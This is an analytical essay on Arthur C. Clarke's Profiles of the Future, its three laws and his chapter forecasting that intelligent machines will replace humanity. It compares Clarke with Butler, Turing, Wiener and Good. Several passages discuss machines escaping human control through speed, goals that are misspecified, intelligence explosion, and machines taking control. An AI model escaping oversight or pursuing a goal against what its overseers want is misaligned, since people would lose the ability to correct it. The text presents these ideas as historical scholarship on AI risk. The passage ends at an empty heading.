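# Arthur C. Clarke's Profiles of the Future and its forecast that machines would succeed humanity

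## What is Profiles of the Future, and what do Clarke's three laws say?

*Profiles of the Future: An Inquiry into the Limits of the Possible* is a collection of essays by the British writer Arthur C. Clarke (1917–2008) about what technology might eventually do. It came out in 1962, and Clarke revised it three times over the next four decades. People mostly remember it for a maxim about elderly scientists, the first of what became Clarke's three laws. It also contains "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter arguing that intelligent machines will replace humans. The book ends with the Chart of the Future, a table of dates for expected inventions that runs to 2100.

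Clarke spent most of the Second World War as a radar instructor in the Royal Air Force. In October 1945 he published an article in the magazine *Wireless World* proposing that satellites could relay radio around the world from geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one spot on the Earth. This was the first such proposal in English, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Clarke, Arthur C*, though some people credit the rocket pioneer Hermann Oberth with the idea as early as 1923. By 1962 Clarke was also a famous science fiction writer, whose novels included *Childhood's End* and *The City and the Stars*.

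### From magazine essays to the Millennium Edition

Clarke's own account of how the book began is slightly inaccurate. In the foreword to the 1999 edition, reprinted in Arsov's *Quotes* (2025), he says it started in 1961 as a series for *Playboy*. But Worlds Without End, a science fiction site, dates one of the chapters, "Rocket to the Renaissance", to 1960, and other accounts put the start of the series in 1958. Kirkus Reviews' *Profiles of the Future*, a notice of the first American edition, describes the pieces as mostly reprints from *Holiday* and *Horizon* as well as *Playboy*.

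The first revision appeared in 1973. Gollancz published the next one as a hardback in London in 1982, according to the catalogue entry Author Wars' *Profiles of the Future*. The SF Encyclopedia gives 1984, the date of the New York edition. The last version, the Millennium Edition, has a foreword from April 1999 and came out in paperback in 2000.

Clarke revised the text between editions. In a list of machines that would have baffled Archimedes, for instance, he had replaced the 1962 edition's television set with a VCR by the 1999 edition. Arsov notes about twenty such changes. Most affect only a word or a sentence, but one cuts almost two pages. A sentence from the 1999 edition therefore isn't reliable evidence of what Clarke thought in 1962.

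### What, and not when

Clarke opens the introduction by conceding that nobody can predict the future in any detail. He tries instead to work out the limits of what any possible future could contain. With a few exceptions, he discusses technology but not the society that will use it, because he thinks scientific extrapolation follows some general laws while politics and economics follow none. "My only concern is with what, not with when," he writes, and he treats ten years and ten thousand as the same for his purposes.

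Clarke deliberately lets the chapters contradict each other. He describes perfect communication and effortless travel each as if the other didn't exist, because either one would leave people with little reason to use the other.

The Chart of the Future fits awkwardly with this, since it predicts when things will happen. Clarke doesn't quite keep to his rule in the introduction either. Just before he states it, at least in the 1999 text, he assesses his own dated guesses. In *Prelude to Space*, a novel he wrote in 1947, he had put the first impact on the Moon in 1959, which was correct, and the first landing in 1978, which was nine years too late.

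Kirkus Reviews complained in 1962 that Clarke "systematizes nothing" and draws no social parallels. The second complaint seems a bit unfair, since he had said he was leaving society out, but his boldest general claim depends on social facts. He claims that whatever is theoretically possible will be built, however hard the engineering, "if it is desired greatly enough". That depends on how much people want something and what they will pay for it. By 1999 he had half admitted this, writing in the new foreword that he had never imagined people would reach the Moon and then abandon it, and that the date of a return depended as much on politics and economics as on technology.

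### Failure of Nerve and Failure of Imagination

The first two chapters are about experts who wrongly declared something impossible. Clarke sorts their mistakes into two kinds. Experts commit a Failure of Nerve when they deny that something is possible even though the known facts already show that it is. They commit a Failure of Imagination when the decisive facts are still undiscovered and they don't allow that such facts might exist. Clarke thinks Failures of Nerve are more common and more shameful, and he calls them a type of cowardice.

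Clarke's best example of a Failure of Nerve is a 1926 paper in which Professor A. W. Bickerton tried to show that no rocket could reach the Moon. Bickerton argued that a projectile needs a speed of about 7 miles a second to escape the Earth's gravity. At that speed, each gramme has an energy of roughly 63,000 joules, or 15,180 calories (half the mass times the square of the speed). Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he could name, contains less than 1,500 calories per gramme. He concluded that the project was impossible because the explosive had only about a tenth of the energy it needed to escape the Earth, even without cargo.

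The arithmetic is fine. Clarke finds two errors in the reasoning around it.

Bickerton's first mistake was choosing nitroglycerine. It explodes violently, but a rocket fuel needs energy, and kerosene and liquid oxygen contain much more of it by weight. This mistake alone would not have invalidated his argument, because no chemical fuel comes anywhere near 15,180 calories per gramme.

Bickerton's second error does defeat his argument. He assumed that the fuel had to escape from the Earth too, but it can burn close to the ground as long as it passes its energy to the payload. A shortfall of ten to one then means burning at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine for every pound sent to the Moon. Clarke grants in a footnote that the true ratio is much worse, because the tanks and the motor also have weight. The Soviet probe Lunik II, which hit the Moon in 1959, needed several hundred tons of propellant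 to deliver half a ton. Bickerton had no excuse for missing the point, since Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia and Robert Goddard in America had worked out the principles of rocket flight before he wrote.

Other cases fit the label less well. At about the time the Wright brothers were fitting a petrol engine to wings, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry a man long distances through the air. When he heard that they had flown, he said instead that such a machine could never carry a passenger as well as a pilot. Clarke calls this a failure of nerve, but he also says that Newcomb "clearly did not understand" the basic principles of aerodynamics. Newcomb therefore lacked knowledge, whether or not he also lacked nerve.

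Clarke's example of the greatest Failure of Nerve in all history comes from December 1945, when Vannevar Bush, who had run America's wartime science, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket with an atomic warhead was "impossible for many years". The bomb weighed five tons, so the rocket would have had to weigh about 200 tons, against 14 for the German V-2. The Americans largely dropped long-range rockets for about five years, while the Soviets built the 200-ton machine. The example is odd because Bush was predicting when such a rocket would be possible, and Clarke had said that timing was no concern of his. Also, by Clarke's own account, bombs had become lighter by the time the Soviet rocket worked, so the military no longer needed one so large, though it did win the Soviets the race into space.

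Clarke's main examples of the Failure of Imagination are Auguste Comte and Ernest Rutherford. Comte, the French philosopher, wrote in 1835 that astronomers could measure the shapes, distances and motions of the heavenly bodies but would never learn their chemical composition. The spectroscope, which identifies elements by the light they give off or absorb, proved him wrong within a few decades. Rutherford, who did more than anyone to uncover the structure of the atom, mocked people who expected to harness its energy. He died in 1937, and physicists started the first chain reaction in Chicago five years later. He had failed to allow for a nuclear reaction that gives out more energy than it takes to start, as uranium fission does.

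Clarke then sets out two lists of sixteen entries each. The first contains things that nobody foresaw much before they arrived, such as X-rays, nuclear energy, photography, transistors, relativity and carbon dating. The second contains things that people had expected for centuries, such as flying machines, submarines and spaceships, but also artificial life, immortality, invisibility, telepathy and communication with the dead. He says that some of these exist, some will exist, and some may be impossible, but he does not specify which.

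The second category, Failure of Imagination, is hard to use because nobody can check for it in advance, whereas a reader can check a suspected Failure of Nerve by going through the argument, as Clarke does with Bickerton. A future discovery might overturn any claim that something is impossible, so the mere possibility of such a discovery can't distinguish telepathy from atomic power.

### The three laws and their dates

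The first law comes from the Rutherford story. Clarke thought that knowing too much about a field can make it harder to imagine its future. So when "a distinguished but elderly scientist" says that something is possible, he is "almost certainly right", but "when he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong". In 1962 Clarke called this simply "Clarke's Law". He added that in physics, mathematics and astronautics "elderly" means over thirty, and that scientists past fifty are good only for board meetings. He was obviously joking about the ages, but he seems to have meant the rest seriously.

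The second law appears in the same essay, as a passing remark with no number. Clarke wrote that the only way to discover the limits of the possible is to go "a little way past them into the impossible". According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Clarke's Laws*, the French translation of the book labelled this remark "Clarke's Second Law", and Clarke accepted the label in a footnote to the 1973 revision.

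The third law is the most famous: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." It first appeared in a letter to *Science* on 19 January 1968, titled "Clarke's Third Law on UFO's", so the laws were already numbered by then. Clarke added it to the book in 1973, in that same footnote, and remarked that three laws had been enough for Newton and he would stop there too.

In the 1999 foreword, Clarke says that all three laws were "originally enunciated in this book". That is true of the first, and of the second if an unnumbered remark counts, but the third appeared elsewhere five years before it appeared in the book. His brief history in the same foreword omits the 1973 revision, which may explain the mistake.

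He has something of a case, though. The Fabius Maximus blog post *Arthur C. Clarke* reproduces an older text of the essay, which it dates to 1962, although the closing lines on the third law must come from 1973 or later. In it Clarke imagines telling a Victorian scientist that two lumps of uranium 235, harmless apart, will release the energy of ten thousand tons of coal when someone brings them together. "That's magic, not science," the scientist replies. If that passage goes back to the first edition, Clarke had the idea in 1962, six years before he worded it as the third law.

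The physicist Chad Orzel, in *Thoughts on Clarke's Laws*, dismisses the second law as empty and objects to the third. He argues that magic is capricious and works for some people on some days, while technology follows consistent rules that a patient observer could find by experiment, so the two are distinguishable. This seems right if the observer has plenty of time. But Clarke's Victorian is seeing for the first time something his physics rules out, and for him the law holds well enough.

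### Is the first law a good guide?

Taken as a rule of inference, the first law means that when eminent older scientists call something impossible, they are wrong most of the time. Testing this would require collecting their denials and counting how many held, but Clarke collects only the ones that failed. A dozen failures, for example, would support the law if there were fifteen denials in all, but refute it if there were a thousand. The two chapters don't indicate the total.

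Correct claims that something is impossible are easy to find. Clarke relies on one himself when he contrasts Edison's light bulb, which critics mocked, with a wild dream like perpetual motion. Orzel offers the example of Bob Park, an elderly and distinguished physicist who spent much of his time calling crank science impossible and, in Orzel's view, was always right. The other half of the law also has exceptions. Orzel points to a long tradition of eminent scientists endorsing ludicrous things late in life, and names the Nobel laureates Brian Josephson and Kary Mullis as two who did so before old age.

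Some of Clarke's failures are also tidier than what happened. He has Richard Woolley, the new Astronomer Royal, declaring in 1956 that space travel "is utter bilge", a year before Sputnik. Arsov reports that Woolley was apparently talking about sensational newspaper stories, and that Clarke acknowledged the misquotation in essays of 1996 and 1998. The line is still there in the 1999 edition. (Woolley remains a fair example, because he had dismissed a whole book on rocketry as impracticable in a 1936 review for *Nature*.)

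Clarke's own statements fit poorly with his first law, under which a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. In the 1999 text, at 81, he writes that no signal can ever outrun light and that the delay will always prevent conversation with anyone on another planet. If the law were reliable, both statements would very probably be false, which hardly any physicist would accept and Clarke plainly didn't. In the same year, according to Scientific American, he scolded the magazine's journalists for not taking cold fusion seriously, a decade after most researchers had dismissed it, and may have quoted the first law at them. Both parts of the law would support him here, because he was an eminent old man who thought cold fusion was possible, and many of those who rejected it were eminent too. But the law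 would decide the question without anyone measuring any heat, which is a good reason not to use it for that purpose.

Isaac Asimov, Clarke's friend and fellow science fiction writer, proposed a correction in a February 1977 article on the popularity of pseudoscience. He argued that when distinguished elderly scientists denounce an idea and the lay public supports it "with great fervour and emotion", the scientists are probably right. Asimov's corollary restores some of the denials that Clarke left out, because it identifies a class of cases, roughly the ones Park dealt with, in which the experts are usually right. But popular enthusiasm is a crude test. In the 1920s the public heard about the Moon rocket through garbled newspaper reports while scientists jeered at it. This was close to the situation Asimov describes, yet the scientists were wrong.

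## Why did Clarke expect machines to surpass and replace humans?

Some experts have declared thinking machines impossible, and Clarke looks for the mistake in their reasoning, much as he did with the Moon rocket. But in "The Obsolescence of Man" he goes further and predicts machine succession, in which intelligent machines replace humans as the leading form of intelligence.

*Playboy* published the chapter before the book came out, in July 1961, under the title "Machina ex Deus", according to the bibliography in Westfahl's *Arthur C. Clarke* (2018). The online notes *Profiles Of The Future / Arthur C. Clarke* give the title as "Machina ex Deux", which looks like a mistake. Arsov's long extracts from the 1999 text show that Clarke later added references to microchips and to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

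### Tools and their makers

Clarke begins with human evolution, writing that it is more accurate to say that "tools invented man" than that man invented tools. In his account, a primate picked up sticks and stones about a million years ago, and using them changed the animal itself. It now had to walk upright and needed skilful hands, but it no longer needed huge canine teeth, because sharp flints did a better job. These are the traits of *Homo sapiens*, and once it appeared the ape-men died out. Clarke quotes the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn, who credited the simplest tools with starting the whole trend of human evolution.

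Clarke thinks that the ape-men's tools caused them to evolve into their successors, humans. He expects humans to be succeeded soon too, this time by the tools themselves, in the form of the machines they have now made.

This twist weakens the analogy more than Clarke admits. The ape-men were replaced by their own descendants, whom natural selection had fitted to use stone axes well, not by the axes themselves. So the prehistoric story supports the claim that inventions change their inventors, and if anything it suggests that computers will lead to a new kind of human. Clarke needs separate reasons to expect an invention to replace its inventor, and he spends most of the chapter on them.

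### Dwarf brains

When the first large electronic computers appeared in the late 1940s, people nicknamed them giant brains. One book was titled *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*, and its author admitted to describing machines as if they were alive but said this helped understanding. Most scientists disliked the nickname. Clarke thought they should have objected to the word "giant" rather than "brains", because he considered computers to be dwarf brains.

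Clarke's evidence is that computers could already translate between languages, compose music and play chess. *Computers*, a popular book of the early 1960s, adds more routine jobs, such as calculating parking fees. Clarke cared less about how well the machines did these things than that they did them at all, because this "breached the barrier between brain and machine". He ranks that step with the discoveries that the Earth goes round the Sun and that humans are animals.

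This won't persuade someone who thinks that machines play chess without thinking. Clarke gave a better argument in *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), another *Playboy* essay. If the brain is a machine, then at least one machine already thinks. Even if the brain differs fundamentally from anything nonliving, a nonliving device might still match or surpass it, just as aeroplanes fly better than birds although they are made of different materials.

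The chapter then addresses the common objection that a computer can't be more intelligent than its programmers because it only carries out their instructions. On this view, a computer may be a million times faster, but a person with enough time and patience could do everything it does. Clarke calls this argument "wholly fallacious" and adds that it should comfort nobody even if it were true.

For the second claim, Clarke relies on Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener accepted that people might in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, but understanding it could take them years or generations. The machine would have acted long before then, so their criticism would come too late to matter. For example, a program that moves a company's money in milliseconds can empty the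 accounts before anyone reads the log, even if every line is easy to follow. Clarke concludes that machines less intelligent than people could escape human control through speed alone.

This holds up well, partly because it assumes so little about the machine. But a machine can escape control without becoming more intelligent than anyone. To be surpassed in intelligence, people would have to build machines that acquire abilities their makers lack. In *Tomorrow's Explorers* (2003), an essay that reuses much of the chapter, Clarke points to machines that learn from experience and don't repeat their mistakes. That does answer the objection, since a programmer can write the rules for learning without knowing what the machine will learn. In 1959, before Clarke's chapter appeared, Arthur Samuel of IBM had reported that a draughts program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

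### A brain in a matchbox

Clarke's main evidence that machines could match the brain is a calculation about size. In the 1950s, he says, a famous neurophysiologist claimed that an electronic copy of the brain would be as big as the Empire State Building and would need Niagara Falls to cool it. Clarke compares this to the old pronouncements that flying machines were impossible. The neurophysiologist was thinking of vacuum tubes, and transistors were much smaller. In 1962 Clarke wrote that a computer as complex as the brain would fit on a single floor of the Empire State Building. By 1999 he had changed the single floor to a human skull, and added a bracketed "Stop Press" that reduced it to a matchbox.

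He treats each neuron, or nerve cell, as a switch. This was a common comparison. In Time's *The Thinking Machine*, the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch likened neurons to relays and vacuum tubes and put their number at about ten billion, the figure Clarke uses. Clarke gives the brain a volume of a tenth of a cubic foot, so its density is:

10¹⁰ neurons ÷ 0.1 cubic foot = 10¹¹ neurons per cubic foot

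The 1999 text compares this with the density that electronic engineers had reached in each decade. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Decade | Electronic components per cubic foot | How many times denser the brain is | Space for ten billion components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | up to 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 cubic feet |
| 1960s | about 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 cubic feet |
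| 1970s | about 100 million | 1,000 | 100 cubic feet |

The 1970s figure wasn't in the 1962 edition, and Arsov doesn't record which densities were. But the 1950s figure fits what Clarke claimed in 1962. The Empire State Building encloses about 37 million cubic feet on 102 floors, or about 360,000 cubic feet per floor, so ten billion components would fill less than a third of a floor (ignoring the wiring and the cooling). The 1999 text is less consistent. It says that a computer on the scale of the brain would already fit inside a skull, but shortly afterwards it keeps the remark that the brain is a thousand times denser than electronics, which was true of the 1970s. Clarke seems to have updated the first passage and forgotten to update the second.

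Clarke bases the matchbox estimate on a calculation by the mathematician John von Neumann that electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient than living ones. Clarke doesn't define "efficient", but it probably refers to energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Divided among ten billion neurons that each fire ten times a second, this comes to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per firing. The theoretical minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly 70 billion times smaller. Clarke's number is therefore reasonable as a comparison between a neuron and the limits of physics, though it doesn't describe any machine that existed.

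He adds that electronic parts are already a million times faster than neurons, and that "speed can often be traded for size". One fast component can do the work of many slow ones, one task after another. In the ideal case, a component a million times faster than a neuron could replace a million neurons, and ten thousand such components could replace the whole brain. A matchbox has about a hundredth of the volume that Clarke gives the brain, so by this reckoning he was cautious.

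However, a machine that simulates neurons in turn has to store the state of every neuron and connection between turns, and extra speed doesn't reduce the storage it needs. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) explains that von Neumann also thought the brain's architecture was fundamentally different from a computer's. An ordinary computer made of parts as slow as neurons would take aeons over calculations that the brain does routinely. The brain can do them because enormous numbers of neurons work at the same time, so its power depends on how they are organised as well as on how many there are.

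Neuroscientists now estimate that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, an AI chip from 2025, has 208 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon that would fit in a matchbox. If one component per neuron were enough, the matchbox brain would already exist, with more than half its transistors to spare. It would also draw more than a thousand watts, so the joke that such a machine would need Niagara Falls has held up better than the joke that it would need the Empire State Building.

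But a transistor in a chip like this is a switch with fixed wiring to a few others, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of other neurons through connections, called synapses, whose strength can change with experience. The brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, nearly five hundred for every transistor on the chip. Recording the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes, the memory of about 350 of these chips, and nobody knows whether one byte would be enough.

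Even this count could be too low or too high. A 1999 mailing-list post, *Re: Volume of Human-Equivalent Intelligence*, notes that dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals, might do some computing of their own, so counting only neurons and synapses would underestimate the brain's capacity. But the brain's memory might be so redundant that a more reliable machine would need much less.

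Even with a correct count, someone would still have to work out how to connect ten billion switches and what to run on them before a machine could think. Clarke partly concedes this when he says that nobody understands the full workings of the brain or expects to in the foreseeable future. Processing speed is also limited. A paper in *Self-Organizing Systems* (1962) calculated an upper bound on how much data a gram of matter can process in a second, and warned against expecting the speed of future supercomputers to overcome every difficulty.

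The calculation refutes the neurophysiologist's claim, which was about size, but it's a poor basis for Clarke's further statement that machines may surpass people "in the very near future". Hardware did turn out to matter a great deal, since today's AI systems owe much of their ability to training on huge numbers of chips. Clarke identified one requirement for machine intelligence, but he wrote as if it were nearly the only one.

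### Flesh as a building material

Clarke also argues that living bodies are badly made. The eye is a camera built from water and jelly, and it sees poorly. He points out that if you close one eye and stare at the G in the middle of "PHOTOGRAPHY", the word fades out three or four letters to either side. The eye also misses infrared and ultraviolet light. No known animal has an organ that detects radio waves or radioactivity, and Clarke doubts that flesh could ever do these jobs.

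Clarke admits that a better eye would give the brain more information than it could handle. The eye's narrow patch of sharp vision may therefore not be a defect, since a person can turn the eye towards whatever matters. People have no organ for sensing radioactivity, but they can carry a Geiger counter. These limits are a good reason to build instruments, but Clarke needs a further reason to replace the person who reads them.

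Clarke's other complaint is that the human body needs so much building and upkeep. He says it has to grow several billionfold as it develops and then replace itself, molecule by molecule, every few weeks. New York City, a much simpler structure, takes hundreds of times longer to rebuild itself. Clarke finds it astonishing that the body has any energy left for thinking. He exaggerates how completely the body replaces itself, because most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime, even though many of their molecules don't.

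Clarke also contradicts his claim that flesh can't compete with machines. In the previous chapter, "Brain and Body", he says the great advantage of bodies over machines is that they constantly rebuild themselves, which keeps them from wearing out and would make them immortal if it worked perfectly. In the book's last chapter, he thinks future industry may well use living or nearly living creatures, and that engineers would be foolish not to, because nature supplies so many marvellous mechanisms for free. Clarke had warned that his chapters would disagree, but it's hard to believe all of these claims at once.

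### Can machines evolve?

Clarke grants that life has one ability machines lack, which is to develop from simple to complex forms on its own. A lifeless planet could hardly get from metal ores to computers without help. He concludes that intelligence can arise only from life but "may then discard it".

To do without life, machines would have to maintain and reproduce themselves. Clarke expects them to, because the general principles of self-repairing and self-reproducing machines "have already been worked out". He seems to have von Neumann in mind again. In an earlier chapter, about a device that could copy any object, he credits von Neumann with showing in 1951 that for any machine people might want, someone could design another machine to build it, and that a machine could even build copies of itself. Clarke adds that "squeaking proof" of this, in the form of newborn babies, arrives more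 than a hundred thousand times a day. Babies show that self-reproduction is possible in flesh, but a computer that reproduced without human help would have to obtain its own metals, run its own power stations and make its own chips.

Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, denies that machines have evolved. He argues that engineers improve them, and that the improvement would stop if humans died out. He also wrote that no machine had ever created a superior machine. That was a fair point in 2018, but it is much weaker now that AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. His main test is whether machines can survive and build other machines without human intervention, which they still can't do.

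This objection weakens Clarke's claim that machines will replace humans more than his claim that they will surpass them. Machines could surpass humans even if human engineers made every improvement, so that claim doesn't require machines to evolve in Scaruffi's sense. But machines could hardly replace humans while depending on them for power and spare parts.

Copying alone wouldn't improve machines, either. In the 1968 *Playboy* essay, Clarke wrote that intelligent machines would set off "a kind of chain reaction" by improving themselves. A computer generation might then last only a few months, and intelligent machines would soon give way to "ultraintelligent" ones, a term he took from the British mathematician I. J. Good. This mechanism is more convincing than the story about ape-men because it explains why each generation of machines would be more intelligent than the one before.

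### The realm of the machine

Clarke calls space the greatest single stimulus to the evolution of machine intelligence. If the known universe were the size of the Earth, he says, the part where people can live without protection would be about the size of an atom. In *Tomorrow's Explorers*, he puts the habitable volume at half a billion cubic miles, from sea level to an altitude of three miles all over the Earth, and says that telescopes sweep a volume at least 10⁶⁰ times greater. By those figures, the habitable part would be even smaller, only about a thousandth as wide as an atom.

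People can travel beyond it, but only by spending most of their effort on staying alive. Machines tolerate far greater extremes of temperature, pressure and gravity, and they can last through journeys that take centuries. Clarke therefore thinks that humans may explore space but only machines can conquer it. His examples in 1962 were the Prospector and Ranger probes, which he had replaced with Voyager and Pathfinder by 1999.

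All this is a good argument for sending robots into space. Clarke also claims that space will make them more intelligent, because intelligence develops through struggle. As a warning, he cites whales and porpoises, whose ancestors left the land for the sea. The unchanging environment there made few demands on their large brains, so as far as anyone knows, they don't use them. But hardship made animals cleverer by killing the less clever ones before they could breed. A probe that survives a century in space learns nothing from it unless someone has built it to learn. Most of space is also at least as unchanging as the sea.

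By 2003 Clarke saw a pattern in the history of space flight. Dogs and chimpanzees had gone up first, then humans, and since the last Moon landing in 1972 only machines had travelled to other worlds. He thought this was "far too remarkable a coincidence" to mean nothing. Politics and money are a simpler explanation, which he had partly given himself in his 1999 foreword.

### Partnership, union and after

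Clarke argues that machines can surpass people, then asks what will happen to humanity. He first expects "a brief Golden Age" in which people enjoy the power of their new partners. After that, humans and machines may combine.

He traces the idea of combining to the physicist J. D. Bernal, whose *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* came out in 1929. Bernal proposed overcoming the body's limitations with mechanical attachments and substitutes, until perhaps only the brain remained of the original. In 1962 Clarke wondered whether Bernal, by then about sixty, ever remembered this "youthful indiscretion". The 1999 text says instead that Clarke had bullied the book back into print in 1968. (Bernal evidently did remember it, because he wrote a new foreword for the reprint.)

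Clarke takes the word "cyborg" from Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline of Rockland State Hospital in New York, who coined it in 1960. They defined it as "an exogenously extended organisational complex functioning as a homeostatic system". Clarke translates this as a body with machines attached or built in that take over or modify some of its functions. A man in an iron lung would qualify, but Clarke is more excited by the possibility that people might join themselves temporarily to a machine and so become a spaceship, a submarine or a television network, moving from one to the next at will. The passage predates all of Clarke's revisions, since the media theorist Marshall McLuhan quoted it in a newspaper review of December 1965 (reprinted in Kuhns, *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*).

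Clarke doesn't think the union of human and machine will last. He says he has given good reasons to think the organic part will become such a hindrance that it must be discarded. But most of those reasons concern eyes, tissues and survival in space. They support discarding the body, but Bernal could have accepted them all and still kept the brain. The better reason is Clarke's claim, in the passage on hardware, that electronic parts are a million times faster than neurons. At that ratio, a machine would do more than eleven days of human-speed work during each second of human thought. Its human partner would contribute very little, though Clarke tells his readers that they have nothing to fear from this.

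Clarke leaves it unclear whether people would die out or turn into machines. The chapter mostly suggests that they would die out, since he compares humans to Neanderthals watching *Homo sapiens* arrive. But in "Brain and Body" he quotes his novel *The City and the Stars*, in which people store themselves as patterns of information and return centuries later in new bodies. Smithsonian magazine's *Inching Closer to Clarke's Prediction* recounts how the aliens in *2001: A Space Odyssey* move first their brains and then their thoughts alone into metal and plastic, until "they were spaceships". If humans did the same, the machines would descend from them much as humans descend from the ape-men. The chapter's opening analogy would fit such machines much better than it fits computers that people merely build.

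## Why did he see nothing to fear, and how did that compare with other early thinkers?

Clarke ends "The Obsolescence of Man" by telling readers not to worry about machine succession. He makes a factual argument that intelligent machines won't be hostile, and a moral argument that nobody should regret it even if machines do replace humans.

Clarke's argument that intelligent machines wouldn't be hostile takes up one paragraph of the 1999 text. Arsov notes no change to it since 1962, though he doesn't note every change. Clarke blames comic strips and low-grade science fiction for the idea that such machines must be malevolent, which he calls almost too absurd to refute. He says people who imagine machines as enemies are projecting aggressive instincts that humans inherited from the jungle. Machines have no such instincts, he argues, because they never lived there. He adds a general law: "The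 higher the intelligence, the greater the degree of cooperativeness." He implies that if humans and machines ever go to war, humans will start it.

The remark about instincts removes one reason to expect hostility. The law is a much bigger claim because it gives a reason to expect friendliness, and Clarke offers no evidence for it. His own chapter includes a case that fits the law poorly, since the less intelligent ape-men and Neanderthals disappeared when *Homo sapiens* arrived.

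Clarke admits that most people would find it bleak to end up as pampered specimens in a museum, even one the size of the Earth, but he doesn't share the feeling. He asks, "No individual exists for ever; why should we expect our species to be immortal?" He borrows Nietzsche's image of man as a rope across an abyss, connecting the animal to the superhuman, and says that this would be a noble purpose to have served.

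### Butler's horses and Turing's heresy

Both fear of machines and reassurance about them were old by the time Clarke wrote. He calls the fear a "tired old cliché" and traces it back through *Frankenstein* and Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* to the Greek myth of Daedalus.

In 1863, while farming sheep in New Zealand, Butler wrote a letter to a newspaper about the evolution of machines. In the extracts quoted in Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, he predicts that humans will become "the inferior race" and that machines will keep them as humans keep horses and dogs. He expects the machines to be kind because they will depend on humans for their existence.

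This is a better reason than Clarke's, since it relies on the machines' self-interest rather than their good nature. But it holds only while the machines depend on us. The United States had more than 20 million horses around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had taken over their work. Clarke expected machines to repair and reproduce themselves, so he couldn't use Butler's argument. Butler doesn't seem to have found it very comforting either, since he ended the letter by calling, perhaps not seriously, for every machine to be destroyed.

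Science fiction writers before Clarke had also disagreed about whether to fear being succeeded by machines. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929) was a warning, while John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) was more optimistic about machines that design themselves and eventually replace humans.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, thought that thinking machines would soon outstrip humans, partly because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to a society in Manchester, he said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. Clarke agreed with that forecast, but he also promised that the machines would be friendly, which Turing did not.

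### What Clarke left out of Wiener

Clarke cites Norbert Wiener for the point that a fast machine can escape control without being clever. Wiener was making a larger argument, and the quotation in Clarke's book leaves out an important warning. Clarke quotes him as saying that machines can transcend some of their designers' limitations, followed by an ellipsis. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) adds that in doing so they may be "both effective and dangerous". A few other words also differ, so Clarke may have used an earlier version rather than making the cut himself.

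Wiener thought machines could be dangerous without being hostile. He describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt from making so many unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also retells "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from the son's employer then tells the man that machinery has killed his son, and offers £200 as consolation.

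Wiener's most serious example is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It has to practise on war games, since enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country. Wiener concludes that if people can't interrupt a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

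Clarke's argument about jungle instincts doesn't address any of this. The bottle factory has no instincts or grudges, and more intelligence would only help it make more bottles. In one sense it already cooperates perfectly, because it does exactly what its owner told it to do. If Clarke means that intelligent machines will do what people would want on reflection, he needs to explain how they would find that out and why they would act on it.

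Wiener also held a view close to the opposite of Clarke's law. People want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and subservient, but he thought these aims conflict. He says clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters.

### Good's explosion

Two years before Clarke's chapter appeared in *Playboy*, I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines could quickly surpass humans. In a 1959 IBM lecture, which Pablo Stafforini quotes on his website, he said that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would follow. He said this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

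Good returned to the social effects of artificial intelligence in a 1962 essay, and in 1965 he published the version that people now quote. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats it as the basic argument for an intelligence explosion. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
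3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

The third step follows from the first two. The fourth also assumes that the improvements don't shrink too fast. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of ability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. The total gain never reaches 20 points. But if each redesign increases the machine's ability by 10 per cent, its ability doubles about every seven redesigns. Good's definitions don't determine which of these would happen.

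Good didn't share Clarke's calm. He began his paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by saying that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Clarke left out this condition when he quoted the sentence in 1968, though Vernor Vinge included it when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993). By 1998 Good suspected that "survival" in his paper's opening should be "extinction", according to autobiographical notes quoted by James Barrat in *Our Final Invention* (2013).

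Clarke's chapter may not describe an intelligence explosion. Arsov's extracts, which leave out parts of the chapter, describe machines that repair and copy themselves but none that design better machines.

### Clarke becomes less sure

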